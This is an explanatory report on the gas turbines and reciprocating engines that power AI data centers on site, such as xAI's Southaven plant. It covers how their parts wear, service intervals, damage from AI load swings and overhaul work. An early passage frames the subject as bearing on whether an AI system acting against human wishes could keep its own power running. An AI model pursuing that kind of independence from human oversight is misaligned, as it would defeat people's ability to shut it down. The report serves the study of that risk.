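# How gas turbines and engines at AI data centers depend on maintenance crews and spare parts

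## What machines generate power on site at AI data centers?

An AI data center is one or more buildings full of specialized chips that train and run artificial intelligence models. The largest data centers use as much electricity as a city, and most of them take it from the public grid. Since 2024, a growing number have generated some or all of their electricity on site by burning natural gas. They use gas turbines, many of them adapted from aircraft engines, and piston engines that can be longer than a bus.

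Parts in gas turbines and engines wear out, and technicians have to inspect and replace them. Few companies can make the parts that are hardest to produce. This matters to the plants' owners, and also to the AI safety question of whether an AI system acting against human wishes could keep its own power supply running. The answer depends first on which machines a campus has, and on whether they supply power all year or only when the grid fails.

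Data center developers build private gas plants mainly to get power sooner than the grid can supply it. Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2025) reported in *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* that developers in Texas were requesting tens of gigawatts of grid power every month, while barely more than one gigawatt was approved in a whole year. (A gigawatt, GW, is 1,000 megawatts, MW, about the output of a large nuclear reactor.) They estimated that AI computing earns $10–12 million a year for each megawatt of capacity, so opening a 200 MW site six months early is worth $1 billion or more. That revenue outweighs the added expense of on-site power, which usually costs more than grid power. The AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, set the precedent in Memphis, where it put a cluster of 100,000 chips into service in four months on rented generators. Gaffney, in *The data center backlash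 comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*, reports that the company also turned to on-site power at its second site because the grid could not deliver enough power soon enough.

### How a turbine and a piston engine work

A gas turbine burns fuel continuously. At the front, a compressor with many rows of spinning blades draws in air and squeezes it. The air then flows into the combustor, where natural gas mixes with it and burns. The hot gas expands through the turbine, another set of bladed wheels, and spins them. Much of the power goes back along the shaft to drive the compressor, and the rest turns a generator to produce electricity. Many jet-derived machines have a separate power turbine at the back to drive the generator, and everything in front of it is essentially a jet engine.

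The combustor and the first turbine stages form the hot section. Burning gas flows over these parts whenever the machine runs, and the turbine blades must withstand it while spinning at thousands of revolutions a minute. Manufacturers therefore make the blades from nickel alloys, often cast as single crystals.

A reciprocating engine works like a car engine but is much larger. A piston draws air and gas into a cylinder and compresses the mixture, which ignites and drives the piston down. The piston then pushes the exhaust out as it rises. A row of pistons turns a crankshaft, which turns the generator. Because the fuel burns in short bursts with cooler air in between, heat strains the metal less than in a turbine. Pandey and colleagues put the operating temperature at around 600–700 °C, much lower than in a gas turbine. The flame is briefly far hotter, so the figure presumably describes the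 exhaust side of the engine. Only some parts of the pistons, combustion chambers and turbochargers need nickel or cobalt alloys, and cast iron, steel and aluminum are enough for the rest. However, an engine has many more moving parts to maintain than a turbine.

### The types in use

Turbine makers sort their products mainly by size and by the temperature of the gas entering the turbine. Hotter gas lets a turbine produce more power from the same fuel, but it makes the turbine more expensive to build and maintain.

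An aeroderivative turbine is a jet engine adapted to drive a generator on the ground. *Aeroderivative Gas Turbines*, Robb's industry survey from about 2018, traces GE's LM2500 and LM6000 to the CF6, an engine that powers wide-body airliners. It traces the FT8, now a Mitsubishi product, to Pratt & Whitney's JT8D. The adapted engines remain light and compact, as aviation requires, and some fit on trailers. The mobile LM2500, sold as the TM2500, arrives on three trailers and can be ready in under 11 days. The mobile FT8 needs two trailers and no concrete foundation, and its owner can operate it remotely.

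Industrial turbines work on the same cycle, but engineers designed them from the start for use on the ground. They generally run cooler and have simpler parts, so they cost less to service but start more slowly. The common models are the Titan series from Solar Turbines, a subsidiary of Caterpillar, and the SGT-800 from Siemens Energy.

Heavy-duty turbines are the large machines used in utility power plants. The newest, known as H-class, run about as hot as a modern jet engine and produce roughly ten times the power of an aeroderivative unit. Utilities usually pair them with a steam turbine that runs on heat from the exhaust. This arrangement, called combined cycle, turns more than 60% of the fuel's energy into electricity, but the plant takes about two years to build after the turbine arrives.

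High-speed reciprocating engines turn at about 1,500 to 1,800 revolutions a minute. Medium-speed engines turn at about 750, which puts less mechanical stress on them. The table uses figures that Pandey and colleagues collected.

| Machine | Size of one unit | Cold start to full output | Operating temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroderivative turbine | 30–60 MW | 5–10 minutes | High |
| Industrial turbine | 5–50 MW | About 20 minutes | Usually lower than aeroderivative |
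| Heavy-duty turbine | Up to several hundred MW | 30 minutes or more in combined cycle | As high as aeroderivative in H-class, lower in older designs |
| High-speed engine | 3–5 MW | About 10 minutes | About 600–700 °C |
| Medium-speed engine | 7–20 MW | About 10 minutes | About 600–700 °C |

Fuel cells, which make electricity from natural gas through a chemical reaction instead of burning it, are also becoming more popular. Walton (2026), in *SpaceX Seeks Texas Air Permit for Fuel Cells*, reported on December 1 that SpaceX wants to install 4 GW of them at a planned computing center in Texas.

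Developers often buy whichever machine is available because turbine makers' order books are so full. According to Pandey and colleagues, a supplier with an early delivery date tends to win the contract whatever its machine's other merits.

### Plants that are running

Some campuses use their generators as bridge power, running on gas until a grid connection arrives and then keeping the machines as backup. Others plan to connect many years from now or never, so their generators will have to power the campus around the clock. Announcements often leave this difference unclear, and tend to count machines on order together with existing ones. At the end of 2025, xAI had the only major AI clusters that did not run on grid power. A year later, its plant in Southaven, Mississippi, is still the clearest example of a large gas plant serving as a campus's main power supply.

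That plant feeds Colossus 2, a data center just across the state line in Memphis. The state and xAI's local company, MZX Tech, agreed on a timetable for removing the plant's temporary machines. The Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026), dated July 30, lists all 69 of them: 34 TM2500s, 21 Mitsubishi FT8s and 14 SMT-130s, which are trailer-mounted versions of Solar's Titan 130. Their combined capacity is about 1,775 MW, and aeroderivative machines account for 87% of it.

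xAI is now shrinking its temporary fleet at Southaven and replacing it with a second gas plant. The Mississippi radio network SuperTalk reported that the company had shut down 11 of the turbines by late August, which matches the timetable. Another 16, including all the SMT-130s, have to stop by December 31, 2026, and the last 42 between March and July 2027. Memphis Flyer, a local newspaper, quotes the company as saying that it is building a permanent 1.2 GW plant with 41 turbines, for which it received an air permit in March 2026. Supply problems have delayed some of these turbines, so the state let 13 of the SMT-130s stay beyond the usual twelve months. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI installs eight converted jet engines*, from early November, describes eight turbines with state permits already supplying the site.

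The older Memphis site, Colossus 1, started on rented equipment, including 16 MW gas turbines made by Solar Turbines and 34 truck-mounted units from the power supplier VoltaGrid, which use high-speed engines from the Austrian maker Jenbacher. The 15 turbines that remain there have permits, and thermal drone images from late January 2026 in Floodlight's *"A different set of rules"* show some of them running.

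The campus in Abilene, Texas, which the developer Crusoe built and Oracle operates for OpenAI, draws mainly on the Texas grid but also has a gas plant of about 360 MW. The plant has five LM2500XPRESS units, a fast-to-install version of the LM2500, and five Titan 350 industrial turbines. *Stargate Abilene*, a profile by the energy-data firm Cleanview, reports that construction ended in January 2026, and Global Energy Monitor's *Longhorn Data Center power station* lists the plant as operating. The plant could not power the campus alone, because the computing equipment needs 824 MW before cooling, according to the research group Epoch AI. Fortune (2026) noted that Oracle has described the turbines as backup, but Global Energy Monitor does not class them as emergency equipment, so it is hard to say how many hours a year they run.

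Crusoe has ordered 29 LM2500XPRESS units in all, totaling nearly 1 GW, but has not said where they will go. Crusoe (2026) also announced a 900 MW plant with batteries for a neighboring campus that will serve Microsoft. Global Energy Monitor lists a further 1,398 MW of gas turbines at Abilene as not yet under construction, and that figure may include the 900 MW plant.

### Plants under construction or on order

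The largest engine project is in Shackelford County, Texas, where VoltaGrid is to supply a Vantage data center campus with 2.3 GW of Jenbacher engines. That would take more than 500 engines if all were the 4.5 MW J624, VoltaGrid's preferred model. The computers need only 1.4 GW. Most of the difference covers cooling on the hottest days, and Pandey and colleagues estimate that spare capacity for breakdowns and maintenance adds another 10–17%. VoltaGrid has since ordered 300 more Jenbacher engines, totaling 1.5 GW, for delivery by 2028, according to Microgrid Knowledge's *Going Deeper to Speed AI Power Faster*. Those engines are for data centers in general, and the announcement does not link them to Shackelford County.

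Buying for speed can leave a plant with a mix of models, as at Meta's Socrates South plant in Ohio, which the pipeline company Williams was still building at the end of 2025. The plant is to deliver 200 MW from 15 gas turbines (nine Titan 130s, three larger Titan 250s and three Siemens SGT-400s) and 15 Caterpillar 3520 high-speed engines. The turbines provide about 260 MW of capacity and the engines 46 MW. Each of the four models needs its own spare parts and has its own service schedule.

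In West Texas, Chevron plans to supply a Microsoft data center with 2.67 GW for 20 years. Turbomachinery Magazine's *Chevron, Microsoft Advance 2.67-GW Gas Power Hub for West Texas Data Center* (2026) says that large GE Vernova turbines will provide most of the power and machines from Solar Turbines the rest. The energy news service Argus reported that the project, named Kilby, will start up without a connection to the local grid. In June, Chevron expected to make its final investment decision by the end of 2026 and to deliver the first power in 2028. Circe Energy, a smaller developer in the same region, has ordered Cummins gas engines as the primary power source for a campus that is to open in phases from 2027, with engine deliveries running until 2030.

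If these projects go ahead, the number of campuses that depend on their own machines every hour of the year will rise sharply around 2027 and 2028. Few campuses do so now, and none has run this way for long.

### Running hours, failures and spare machines

Operators measure a turbine's age in fired hours, the hours it has spent burning fuel. Idle time doesn't count, and an hour at half power counts the same as an hour at full power, although the wear may differ.

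When sensors detect something dangerous, such as strong vibration or overheating, the protection system cuts off the fuel and the machine stops within moments. This is called a trip. Any unplanned loss of a generating unit is a forced outage, whether the machine trips or a technician finds a crack and keeps it off. A forced outage may last minutes if the cause was a faulty sensor, or months if a blade broke and wrecked the stages behind it. Batteries help with short outages. xAI has large Tesla batteries beside its turbines, but such installations typically store two to four hours of power.

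A plant needs spare machines to cover longer outages. Suppliers to off-grid campuses often recommend an N+1+1 layout, in which N units can carry the full load, the first extra unit covers a breakdown, and the second allows one machine to be out for maintenance. With small machines, each "1" may stand for several units. At Socrates South, some of the turbines are to run steadily while others wait their turn for service, and the piston engines start quickly if one or two turbines trip. Pandey and colleagues also sketch 200 MW model plants that follow the same rule.

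By contrast, most aeroderivative turbines in the United States have traditionally served in peaking plants, which run only when demand is high or when wind and solar output drops. According to Robb, one large GE model in California typically runs for two to four hours per start. A peaking turbine that runs for three hours on 200 days of the year accumulates 600 fired hours, while a turbine that never stops accumulates 8,760, almost 15 times as many. If a service were due after, say, 24,000 fired hours, the peaking plant would reach it in 40 years and the data center campus in two years and nine months.

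The comparison somewhat understates wear at the peaking plant, because starts wear a turbine too. Each start heats the metal quickly, and each stop cools it again. A manager at the repair company MTU Maintenance told Robb that peaking machines tend to show more heat damage and metal fatigue. A campus turbine avoids most of this heating and cooling, and its wear comes mainly from long exposure to hot gas.

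Spare machines reduce the number of hours each machine runs if the operator rotates them. At Socrates South, turbines taking turns at full output to supply 200 MW would each run for about 6,700 fired hours a year. If the operator instead kept all of them running at part load, so that the others could pick up the load at once when one tripped, each would run for nearly 8,760 hours. Most of the temporary turbines at Southaven may stay for only twelve months, so they cannot run for more than 8,760 hours there, and much of their heavy maintenance may fall due after they have left.

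## What wears out inside a gas turbine, and how is its service interval calculated?

Most of the wear that determines when a gas turbine needs servicing occurs in the hot section. The first row of turbine blades often works in gas hotter than the blades' melting point. The blades survive because cooler air from the compressor flows through channels inside them and a ceramic coating on their hottest surfaces slows the flow of heat into the metal. The spin of the rotor also pulls each blade outward with a force of several tonnes.

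### How hot parts fail

Metal that carries a load at high temperature slowly and permanently stretches, which engineers call creep. Over thousands of hours, a blade grows slightly longer until it rubs against the casing or breaks. Creep speeds up sharply as the metal gets hotter, so a blade with a blocked cooling channel can fail long before its neighbors. Creep tends to start at the boundaries between the metal's grains, which single-crystal blades don't have.

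Oxidation wears away the blade surface. The alloys and their coatings contain aluminum, which reacts with oxygen in the hot gas to form a thin protective layer of oxide. As bits of this layer flake off, new oxide forms and uses up more aluminum. Once the aluminum runs low, oxygen reacts with the rest of the alloy and the blade wall gets thinner.

Hot corrosion is a faster chemical attack. Sodium, often from salt in the air, combines with sulfur from the fuel to form a salt that melts on the blade and dissolves its protective skin. Heavy oil can also contain vanadium and lead, which speed up corrosion. Natural gas causes far less hot corrosion, according to *Factors influencing maintenance intervals for gas turbines*, a summary by the British engineering research organization TWI. At a campus that burns clean pipeline gas, the main concern is therefore contaminants in the intake air.

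Thermal fatigue comes from changes in temperature. During a start, the thin edges of a blade heat up within seconds while its thick root stays cool. The cool metal restricts the expansion of the hot metal, which strains both. A shutdown reverses the strain. After many cycles, cracks appear, often at the edges or around the cooling holes.

Long running and frequent starts both damage coatings. An oxide layer grows beneath the ceramic while the turbine runs, and the ceramic and the metal expand by different amounts at every start. When a patch of coating breaks away, the metal under it runs hotter, so creep and oxidation speed up there.

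Creep, oxidation and hot corrosion continue as long as the parts are hot, so they limit the life of a turbine that runs steadily. In a peaking turbine, thermal fatigue usually sets the limit.

The compressor fouls when dust, salt and oil get past the air filters and cake onto its blades. It then moves less air, so the turbine produces less power. If the operator burns more fuel to recover the lost output, the hot section wears faster. In *Updating calculations of maintenance intervals, factored hours*, the turbine consultant Williams describes a turbine in an industrial area that lost 3% of its output in one month of freezing weather.

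Washing removes most of the dirt, but crews can't always wash a running turbine. The incoming air usually has to be at least 50 °F (10 °C), because it cools as it speeds up at the inlet and the water could freeze. Williams describes a compressor that failed just after a wash at 27 °F. For cold weather he recommends an old factory method: a technician slowly pours about nine pounds of dry rice into the air inlet, and the grains scour the blades and then burn up in the combustor. At the turbine in the industrial area, this kind of cleaning restored about 2% of the output.

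### GE's formula for heavy-duty turbines

GE Vernova, the energy company that GE spun off in 2024, publishes a maintenance guide, GER-3620, for its heavy-duty turbines. The guide sets separate limits for fired hours and starts because running and starting cause different kinds of damage. For the hot section of a typical E-class turbine, an older and cooler-running type, the basic limits are 24,000 hours and 1,200 starts. An inspection is due when the turbine reaches either limit.

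Some other manufacturers combine the two counts by adding a fixed number of hours for each start, though TWI notes that the rules vary by manufacturer. The method matters for turbines that both run and start a lot. After 12,000 hours and 600 starts, a turbine has used half of each GE allowance. If each start counted as 20 extra hours, the same turbine would have reached 24,000 hours, which is GE's full allowance for hours.

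To adjust the limit in hours for a particular plant, the operator divides 24,000 by the maintenance factor. This is an average of how severe each way of running is, weighted by the hours spent in it:

maintenance factor = (f₁t₁ + f₂t₂ + …) ÷ (t₁ + t₂ + …)

Here t₁, t₂ and so on are the fired hours in each way of running, and f₁, f₂ and so on are the severity factors. Base load, the highest output that the manufacturer rates for continuous running, has a factor of 1 if the turbine burns clean natural gas and nobody injects water or steam. Dirtier fuel raises the factor, and so does firing the turbine harder to get more than its base-load output. For this extra heat, GE gives

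f = exp(0.018 ΔT) for B- and E-class turbines, and

f = exp(0.023 ΔT) for the hotter F-class,

where ΔT is the rise in firing temperature above its base-load value, in degrees Fahrenheit. Wear thus doubles with every 39 °F in the older classes and every 30 °F in the F-class.

| Firing temperature above base load | Severity factor, B/E-class | Severity factor, F-class |
|---|---|---|
| 25 °F (14 °C) | 1.6 | 1.8 |
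| 50 °F (28 °C) | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| 100 °F (56 °C) | 6.0 | 10.0 |

In GE's worked example, a plant that runs in several different ways has an average factor of 1.22, which lowers its hours limit from 24,000 to about 19,700 (24,000 ÷ 1.22). An E-class turbine would have the same factor if it fired at 100 °F above base load for just 4.4% of its hours and ran at base load for the rest. However, the plant in GE's example starts so often that it reaches its starts limit first, so its inspection is due after 3.9 years.

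A campus turbine that runs continuously at base load on clean gas has a factor of 1 and reaches 24,000 hours after 1,000 days. It might start only a few dozen times in that period, so the limit on starts hardly matters. Trips from full load use up the allowance of starts faster because they cool the hot parts abruptly. GE counts a start that ends in a full-load trip as eight starts, so about 150 of them, or roughly one a week over the 1,000 days, would use up an allowance of 1,200 starts.

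Starts matter more if the operator shuts turbines down when demand is low. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (Ghosh, Mohammed and Sadi, 2026) describes data centers that answer users' queries as needing 90–100% of their rated power in business hours but only 45–50% in the early morning. If such a campus stopped some of its turbines for eight hours every night, each of those turbines would start 365 times a year. It would reach 1,200 starts after 3.3 years and 24,000 operating hours after 4.1 years.

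The operator could instead keep every turbine running at part load. Whether this slows wear depends on how the turbine reduces its output. According to TWI, the gas temperature drops by up to 10% when a turbine without a steam cycle runs at 80% load. In a combined-cycle plant, the controls restrict the airflow to keep the exhaust hot for the steam cycle, so the gas stays near its full temperature until load falls to around 70%. GE has therefore been reluctant to give a general maintenance credit for running at part load.

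Williams thinks GE's service intervals are too cautious for turbines that often run below their base-load temperature. He used 19 months of control-system data, starting in June 2023, to find how long a GE 6B, a small heavy-duty turbine, ran below that temperature. Williams then extended GE's overfiring formula to these lower temperatures and concluded that the service interval could be about 9% longer. The calculation covers one machine and doesn't measure wear directly, although Combined Cycle Journal's *Are your GE B/E-Class hot parts and rotor* also reports longer life in turbines that run below full load. On a campus where spare turbines share the load, so that each runs below full load, a 9% gain would add about three months to a service interval of 1,000 running days.

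### How manufacturers count wear in aeroderivative turbines

GER-3620 does not cover aeroderivative turbines, so its formula doesn't apply to most of the capacity at Southaven. For the LM2500XPRESS and TM2500, GE counts the hours the turbine runs on gas. According to GE's *Plant benefits*, hot-section work is typically due after 25,000 hours, so a peaking plant that runs 10% of the time could go about 30 years before its first such service. GE evidently doesn't count starts in that estimate. Chhibber likewise gives an overhaul interval in hours for the SGT-A35, a Siemens turbine based on a Rolls-Royce jet engine.

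Starts still wear these machines, as the MTU manager told Robb. But aircraft engines heat up and cool down on every flight, so their designers use thin casings and light rotors that change temperature more evenly than the thick metal of a heavy-duty turbine. Manufacturers and owners also look for damage directly instead of relying on a formula. In this approach, which comes from aviation and is called on-condition maintenance, technicians inspect a part periodically and leave it in service as long as it is sound. GE's *Benefits* describes a service that recommends when each turbine should stop for work, based on live sensor data, inspections at the plant and experience with similar turbines.

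The US Navy has roughly 400 LM2500 gas turbines powering its ships. Driscoll, Patterson and colleagues reported in 2011 that it ran them until they failed instead of removing them after a set number of hours. But a ship's turbine rarely runs at full power for long, so the Navy's experience can't show how long a data center turbine would last at a constant high load.

An hour count or a camera inspection of the blades can also miss wear elsewhere in the machine. Combined Cycle Journal's *Aero perspectives* reports that several LM2500s had worn splines, the interlocking teeth that connect two shafts, with too little oil around them. Operators usually found the problem when an engine would not restart after a shutdown. On some engines, fuel hoses had also worn where they touched other parts.

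### Do the power swings of AI training damage turbines?

GE's severity factors assume steady running, but a campus that trains AI models may not have a steady load. During training, thousands of chips calculate together, pause together to exchange results or save their progress, then resume. Ghosh and colleagues describe dips in load that last a few milliseconds, and network faults that can leave chips idle for several seconds. A campus without a grid connection has to absorb each swing with its own machines, whereas many generators would share it on the public grid.

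When demand jumps, a generator has to deliver the extra power at once, before the turbine can burn more fuel. The energy comes from the spinning rotor, which slows slightly, and the fuel valve then opens to restore its speed. The effect on the machine depends largely on how often demand rises and falls. Siemens Energy's *Impact of AI workload and E Statcom as a mitigation measure* (2025) associates 5 to 55 swings a second with damage to shafts and turbines, and 0.5 to 5 a second with faults in the controls. Slower swings, or several large load changes a day, can cause mechanical or thermal fatigue.

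Slow swings in power demand are a greater risk to the hot section than fast ones. If demand recovers within a fraction of a second, the fuel flow has little time to change and the blades stay at nearly the same temperature. If demand stays low for several seconds or minutes, the controls cut the fuel and the hot parts cool, then reheat when the chips resume work. Each of these cycles strains the metal less than a full start does, but a training campus could go through a great many.

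Fast swings in demand can damage the shaft by twisting it. The turbine and generator rotors behave like heavy weights joined by a stiff spring, and they can turn back and forth against each other at certain natural frequencies. If demand pulses at one of these frequencies, every pulse adds to the twist. EPRI (2026), a research institute funded by electric utilities, warns that pulsing data center loads could fatigue a turbine shaft in this way and eventually damage it. Resonance has led to shaft failures before, at the Mohave power plant in 1970 and again in 1971, though in that case it was an electrical resonance between a transmission line and a generator.

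The most detailed calculation is in *Limiting the Impact of AI Data Centers on Fatigue Life* (Hossain, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026), which modeled two generators on a small test grid. At the most dangerous frequency, each could tolerate a sustained swing of only about 1% of its rated power without losing fatigue life. On a larger test grid with twelve data centers, the swing at one generator reached 56 MW, three times its limit, and the team calculated that the shaft would break. This could happen within days, because steel stressed above its fatigue limit usually fails within a few million cycles, and a shaft that twists 20 times a second completes 1.7 million a day.

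A campus turbine may tolerate power swings better or worse than the modeled turbines. The model represented the long shafts of steam turbines with several stages, the team chose cautious assumptions, and swings at other frequencies did much less harm. Tesla, which sells batteries for smoothing power, funded the work, and two of its employees co-wrote it. But a turbine on an off-grid campus can face far larger swings than one on the grid. In a simulation by Ghosh and colleagues, demand moved between 200 and 300 MW, so each of the eight turbines had to absorb a swing of 12.5 MW, or about 31% of its capacity. The risk depends on how much of that swing occurs at a natural frequency of the shaft.

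Finding out requires detailed data on the masses and stiffness of the shaft. This data has to come from the manufacturer, which does not usually supply it when a plant is built (Giffin, 2025).

Wear also depends on the turbine's design. In an LM2500, only hot gas links the hot section's rotor to the separate power turbine, so a jolt from the generator twists the power turbine's shaft but does not reach the hot section directly. Many industrial turbines spin too fast to drive a generator directly and need gears in between. *AI Data Centers Time to Power*, a GE Vernova white paper by Chaaban, Hart and De Simone, warns that repeated twisting can damage gear teeth and couplings as well as shafts. ESIG (2026), a group of power-system engineers, says that fluctuating current also stresses the generator and turbine.

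Reports of actual damage are beginning to appear, though with few details. *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (Malik, 2026) draws on interviews with more than three dozen people in the power and data center industries. One said that gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis had developed cracks, and that batteries now smooth the power swings there. SpaceX did not respond to Malik's request for comment. The head of a company that supplies hydrogen for fuel cells said that turbines had also cracked at much smaller data centers in Britain, and several people reported broken cranks in small gas engines. According to a news article excerpted on the link blog skybrian, Chaudhuri, who co-wrote the shaft study, has heard of generator shafts snapping, including one on a machine of at least 50 MW.

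These accounts suggest that power swings are probably damaging turbines at some sites, but they don't show how common the damage is. Malik does not say which parts of the Colossus turbines cracked or how many hours they had run. Ordinary thermal fatigue also cracks hot parts, and a rented turbine may arrive with years of wear from earlier jobs. An inspection report that located the cracks and compared them with those in similar turbines on a steady load would largely settle whether power swings caused them.

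### How far batteries and other equipment prevent the damage

A battery can take over the swings and leave the turbines with a nearly constant load. Its speed matters more than its capacity, because a 100 MW swing that lasts one second moves only 28 kWh, while a single modern battery container stores more than 6,000 kWh. Ghosh and colleagues put a lithium battery's response time at about a tenth of a second, whereas a gas turbine changes its output by only 10–15% of full load per minute. Pulses too fast for a battery need supercapacitors, which respond within about a millisecond.

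The battery also needs the right controls. Ghosh and colleagues first simulated their 300 MW campus with eight turbines and no battery. The electrical frequency rose as high as 61.5 Hz, above the normal 60 Hz, and adding two more turbines helped only partly. The large swings remained with a battery and solar system that followed the frequency set by the turbines, but a grid-forming system, which sets the frequency itself, absorbed them and kept the frequency close to normal.

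The grid-forming system was four times as large as the other, so the two differed in more than their controls. It also ran alongside only four turbines, with a combined capacity of at most 160 MW. Demand never fell below 200 MW, so the batteries and solar panels had to supply at least 40 MW at all times, and the turbines could never have recharged the batteries. A campus that depends on gas would need more turbines. The team also did not calculate the stress on the turbine shafts.

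Flywheels and synchronous condensers store energy in a spinning mass. A synchronous condenser is built like a generator but has no engine to drive it, and it draws a little power to keep turning. When demand jumps, it slows slightly and releases energy, so the turbines' speed changes less. The turbines still take part of every jump, because all the machines on the same circuit share it. A flywheel connected through power electronics can take over more of the change in load, as a battery does, and frequent cycling wears it less than a battery. Malik names flywheels among the equipment that new data centers use too little, but cites no measurements of how well they protect turbines.

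Siemens Energy, which sells such equipment, recommends installing an E-STATCOM at the data center to stop the swings at their source. An E-STATCOM combines power electronics with fast energy storage. Chaaban and colleagues propose that turbines supply most of the power at a steady rate while batteries, supercapacitors and related devices handle fast changes. Their charts illustrate how such a system would work and don't show results from a working site.

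The batteries that protect turbines from swings in power demand can themselves wear out quickly. According to Malik, some operators have had to replace them after months or even weeks. If a campus has no replacements, its turbines are exposed to the swings again.

Data center operators can also smooth demand without extra hardware or spare parts. They can set the chips to draw a minimum amount of power and to change their draw gradually, or give them dummy calculations to do during pauses. However, the dummy work wastes electricity and so burns more gas.

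## When must a turbine be opened, and what does the work involve?

Gas turbine maintenance has three main levels. In a borescope inspection, a technician examines the inside of the closed engine with a camera probe passed through small ports. Hot-section work means repairing or replacing the combustor and the first turbine stages. In a major overhaul, specialists take the whole machine apart, check every component, and repair or replace the worn ones. A turbine that powers a campus continuously on clean gas typically needs a borescope inspection once or twice a year, hot-section work after about three years and a major overhaul after nearly six.

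### How long each machine can run

The table converts running hours into years of continuous operation, at 8,760 hours a year.

| Machine | Borescope inspection | Hot-section work | Major overhaul |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE LM2500 | 4,000 hours (5–6 months) | 25,000 hours (2.9 years) | 50,000 hours (5.7 years) |
| GE LM6000 | 4,000 hours (5–6 months) | 25,000 hours (2.9 years) | 50,000 hours (5.7 years) |
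| Siemens Energy SGT-A35 (aeroderivative) | About yearly | — | 50,000 hours (5.7 years) |
| Siemens Energy SGT-800 | About yearly | — | Up to 60,000 hours (6.8 years) |
| Solar Titan series | About yearly | — | About 30,000 hours (3.4 years) |
| GE 7HA (heavy-duty) | About yearly | 25,000 hours (2.9 years) | 50,000 hours (5.7 years) |

VBR Turbine Partners' *Gas turbine overhaul* cites GE's recommendation of 50,000 hours between overhauls for the LM2500 and LM6000. The 7HA has the same limit in hours, but frequent starts or a high maintenance factor can make the work due sooner. Combined Cycle Journal mentions borescope inspections of the LM6000 at 4,000 and 8,000 hours, and LM2500 owners generally inspect their engines at similar intervals. Operators of the other machines commonly inspect them about once a year.

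The dashes stand for hot-section intervals that manufacturers usually set in their manuals and service contracts. TWI gives a typical figure of 24,000 equivalent operating hours across most makes, which includes extra hours for starts. The 30,000 hours for the Titans is an industry rule of thumb, and a particular turbine's contract may set a different number. Solar Turbines offers a longer time between overhauls for the Titan 130, depending on how the owner runs it.

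The 60,000 hours that Siemens Energy's *Flexible maintenance* gives for the SGT-800 are also equivalent hours, and they are an upper limit. Some SGT-800s need work much sooner. GE (2020), which also services some competitors' machines, expected to lengthen the maintenance interval of an SGT-800 at a power plant in Ufa, Russia, from 20,000 to 25,000 hours.

Better parts can extend the intervals. GE says its Xtend upgrade for the basic LM2500 and TM2500 doubles the life of the hot section to 50,000 hours through improved materials, coatings and cooling. The hot section then lasts until the major overhaul, so the owner skips one replacement in every overhaul cycle. Some newer engines have longer intervals without an upgrade. Robb gives up to 36,000 hours for the hot section of the LM9000, a larger aeroderivative turbine based on a Boeing 777 engine, and up to 72,000 hours between overhauls.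 Navrotsky (2013) described longer-lasting components for the SGT-600, a smaller relative of the SGT-800, that raised its inspection interval from 20,000 to 30,000 equivalent hours. This reduces the number of inspections over 120,000 hours from five to three.

An extension may cover only one section of a turbine. *Extending Mean Time Between Overhauls* (Chhibber, 2019) describes how Siemens doubled the overhaul interval for the power turbine of an SGT-A35 from 50,000 to 100,000 hours. Engineers took apart a unit that had run to the old limit and found heavy oxidation on the first-stage vanes and blade tip seals, so they specified a protective coating. They also calculated that creep would stay within acceptable limits for 100,000 hours. But the power turbine sits behind the jet engine, in cooler gas, and doubling its interval cut planned downtime over 25 years by only about 20%. This suggests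 most of the downtime comes from work on the rest of the machine.

### Borescope inspections

The operator first shuts the turbine down, lets it cool, and locks off the fuel and electricity so nobody can start it by mistake. One or two technicians then remove plugs from the casing and feed in a thin probe with a light and a camera at its tip. They turn the rotor slowly so every blade in a row passes the lens. They photograph any cracks, burns, rubbed tips or missing coating, measure them on the screen and compare them with the limits in the manual. The job usually takes about a day. While the turbine is stopped, crews often change filters, sample the oil and check the magnetic plugs that catch metal particles from worn bearings.

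If the damage is within limits, the turbine goes back into service, sometimes with the next inspection moved earlier. GE Vernova offers a preliminary risk rating based on the photographs and the turbine's fired hours, fuel, repair history and how it has been run.

These inspections find faults that sensors miss. Combined Cycle Journal reports a case from MTU Maintenance in which a plate inside an LM6000 combustor separated within 2,000 hours of an overhaul. The instruments showed nothing obviously abnormal, but a scheduled borescope inspection revealed the damage. On other LM6000s, the inspections at 4,000 and 8,000 hours have found faulty check valves, small parts that keep cooling air from leaking. GE advises plants to stock a spare set of these valves and a spare of the pump that moves the adjustable compressor vanes, because faults in that pump have shut engines down.

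Crews can repair some of the damage they find without sending the engine away. For example, blades near the back of the LM6000's compressor sometimes show damage at the first or second inspection after an overhaul. GE suggests removing the upper half of the compressor casing at the plant and replacing the blades there.

If Crusoe's 29 LM2500XPRESS turbines all ran continuously, they would need about 64 borescope inspections a year, or more than one a week.

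### Replacing a hot section

A crew can replace the hot section of an LM2500 at the plant because the engine comes apart in modules. The technicians disconnect the fuel, air and sensor lines and separate the power turbine from the front of the engine. They use hoists and special fixtures to remove the high-pressure turbine and the combustor, then install new or reconditioned ones delivered beforehand. They check that the gap between the blade tips and the casing is wide enough to prevent rubbing but narrow enough to limit gas leakage. After reconnecting everything, they start the engine and raise its output in steps while monitoring vibration and temperature.

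Each replacement takes the turbine out of service for about three days, judging by GE's figures for the Xtend upgrade, which saves 144 hours by skipping one replacement in each of two overhaul cycles. A handful of people can do the work if they have the right tools and all the parts are ready.

VBR Turbine Partners' *Overview hot section & major overhaul process* (2025) puts the cost at €550,000 to €1.2 million for an LM2500 and €1.3 million to €2.2 million for an LM6000. VBR is a Dutch company that sells advice on such projects. Three days' wages for a small crew are a tiny fraction of these sums, so most of the money must go to parts and their repair.

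Restarting a turbine after maintenance is risky because the work can introduce new faults. Combined Cycle Journal describes an LM6000 that ran for 70,000 hours without a vibration problem and then began to vibrate as it warmed up after a hot-section repair. EPRI warns that incorrect reassembly of a gas turbine can lengthen an outage and lead to catastrophic failure and deaths.

### Major overhauls and exchange engines

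An aeroderivative engine normally leaves the plant for its major overhaul. It is light enough for a crew to lift out of its enclosure and put on a truck. The generator, the enclosure and most of the pipes and controls stay behind.

In the process VBR Turbine Partners describes, the owner draws up a preliminary list of work before the engine leaves, asks licensed depots for quotes and chooses one. The depot separates the engine into modules and the modules into individual parts. Its staff assess every part and decide with the owner which to repair and which to replace. The depot and owner then agree on a provisional scope and price, which may change if the work uncovers more damage. The depot rebuilds the modules, reassembles and tests the engine, and ships it back.

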